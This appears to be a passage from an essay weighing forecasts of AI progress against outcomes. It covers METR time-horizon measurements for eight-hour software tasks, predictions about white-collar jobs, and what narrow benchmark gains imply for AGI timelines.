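Forecasts of test scores are sometimes accurate or too high. The AI Digest respondents, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, also forecast scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that their forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems (forecast 1.1, actual 1.13). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs and requests (forecast 88%, actual 81%), and too low on a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, actual 82%). Forecasting a score one year ahead is much easier than forecasting it five years ahead, and differences in outlook affect the forecast less.

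### Eight-hour software tasks

LEAP's forecast for long software tasks uses METR's time horizon, which measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030. Forecasting Research reports a median of 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

The 80% threshold matters a great deal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to each model's results, in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Greenblatt expected the trend at the end of 2026 to be roughly at the level of a model that succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour tasks. On such a curve, the odds of success fall by a constant factor of about 1.8 each time the task doubles in length, so they are even at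 16 hours and 1.8 to 1, or 64%, at eight hours. A model reported as having a 16-hour time horizon could therefore fail about a third of the tasks in LEAP's question.

The task set also matters. METR's older set had few very long tasks, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. That month it put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. When LEAP's survey opened three weeks earlier, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

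In November, METR reported results on a new set of longer, harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the best public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the curve for such a model is as steep as in the example above, its 80% horizon is about five hours, and it succeeds on about 73% of eight-hour tasks.

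| Basis of the estimate | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Old tasks, measured in May 2026 (Mythos Preview) | 3.1 hours |
| Old tasks, extended to November at one doubling every four months | About 9 hours |
| New tasks, inferred from 27 hours at 50% | About 5 hours |
| Naam's reconstruction from general capability scores, September 2026 | 26.7 hours |

The last row comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which converts models' scores on a broad index of AI ability into METR's units in order to criticise such extrapolations. Some of the estimates are below eight hours and others above, but even from the five-hour estimate, METR's doubling time would put the milestone in early 2027, at least a year or so before most superforecasters expected it and about three years before most experts did.

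The experts' numbers imply a strange slowdown. The length doubles about every seven months between April (1.5 hours) and December (3.4 hours), but then only about every three years to reach eight hours in 2030. Perhaps the experts expected growth to stall, or chose 2030 because it felt like a cautious answer.

Other analyses support the speed of growth more than the exact horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That would put the five-hour estimate anywhere from about two hours to more than 11.

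The 50% and 80% time horizons may be wrong in opposite directions. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the task lengths might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though it was very unsure of both figures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes, so some of the early growth in time horizons was easy to achieve. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises with length much as METR assumed, so this problem does not affect the recent growth.

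Predictions from within the field have been much closer than the panel's. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says she forecast in January that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours). November's 27 hours is close to her original figure, though METR measured it on harder tasks than she had in mind.

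No executive seems to have given a date for AI completing eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The nearest substitute is Greenblatt's timetable for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI. He thought that meeting the forecast would require AI to succeed on the vast majority of one-to-two-day tasks by June 2026. He was describing engineering work inside Anthropic, where he expected time horizons to be about half as long as on METR's tasks. In May, METR's measurements were well short of what his timetable required, so progress on long tasks has been slower than Anthropic's date seemed to require. It has still been faster than LEAP's experts expected.

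### White-collar jobs

It is too early to judge the forecasts about jobs. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in America to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030. Murphy and colleagues compare this with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from a 4% fall to a 5% rise. Amodei has warned that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years.

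These are different quantities, but an example with invented round figures shows how far apart the forecasts are. In a group of 100 people who want to work, four are unemployed and 48 have white-collar jobs. If six of the white-collar workers lost their jobs and found no other work, unemployment would reach 10% and white-collar employment would fall by 12.5%. If unemployment reached 20% in the same way, white-collar employment would fall by a third. Even experts at the pessimistic end of the middle half did not expect a fall close to either figure.

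The two sides were forecasting different things, which may explain part of the gap. LEAP asked about the total number of jobs, whatever the cause, and a growing economy could add office jobs in some firms while AI removed them in others. Unemployment could also reach 10% in an ordinary recession, so that figure alone wouldn't prove Amodei right about AI. Unlike a proof or a test score, both job totals and unemployment depend on how quickly employers adopt AI and where laid-off workers go next.

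### The ordering on narrow milestones

Executives expected faster change than experts did on both milestones that the two sides addressed, mathematics and jobs. The gap for mathematics was about 12 years, compared with about 19 between Legg's date for AGI and the date researchers gave in 2023 for HLMI. The mathematics question describes a specific result, so vague definitions of AGI can't fully explain why the two sides give different dates. The difference between experts and superforecasters is less consistent. LEAP found little difference between them on the mathematics question, but the superforecasters' date for eight-hour tasks was two years earlier than the experts'.

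The milestones reached so far came after the executive's date and before the experts'. In mathematics, the outcome was far closer to the executive's date. These few well-known forecasts don't show that executives are generally reliable, and Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed completely. The cases also share a feature that may have made them unusually favourable to people who expect rapid progress.

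### From checkable tasks to AGI

A computer can check a Lean proof or run a program's tests without human help, so developers can let a model attempt millions of such problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. They can't easily do this for choosing a research direction, because the result may take years to judge. This method should bring the fastest progress in mathematics and programming, so beating the experts' dates there is weak evidence about how soon AI will be able to do management or nursing.

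Some of METR's November tests required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Another November test used real work from the research organisation Epoch AI. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard expected of an employee.

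Even within software, success on a test may not carry over to a job. METR's human times come from skilled contractors who, like recent hires, are new to the project. Someone who knows the code could finish many of the tasks sooner, so eight hours on METR's scale is less than a day of an experienced employee's work. Naam compared his reconstruction with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI. His ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, less than a hundredth of the 26.7 hours he had reconstructed.

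An 80% success rate is a severe standard for everyday requests. If a quarter of them are impossible or too unclear for anyone to complete, no system can reach 80% at any task length. Naam considers this objection in an addendum, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. The true figure for ordinary work is probably between 12 minutes and 27 hours, a range wide enough to be consistent with both early and late AGI dates.

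Definitions of AGI make the problem worse. LEAP's definition covers every desk occupation, so an AI that solved all the remaining Millennium Prize Problems still wouldn't qualify if it did a headteacher's job poorly. A panelist whose mathematics forecast was 12 years too late could still be right about AGI, if the hardest occupations have little in common with proving theorems.

Progress on narrow tasks could bring AGI much closer through AI research itself, which involves a lot of programming and many experiments with measurable results. If AI becomes good enough at those parts to speed up the whole field, researchers may also find ways to train it on work that is harder to check. METR's report on Anthropic is the best evidence that this has begun. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the report's range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times the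 earlier pace. Poor judgement could still hold AI back for many years at 1.3, but if the speed-up is 3 and rising, the experts' dates for AGI could turn out to be as much too late as their date for the mathematics was.
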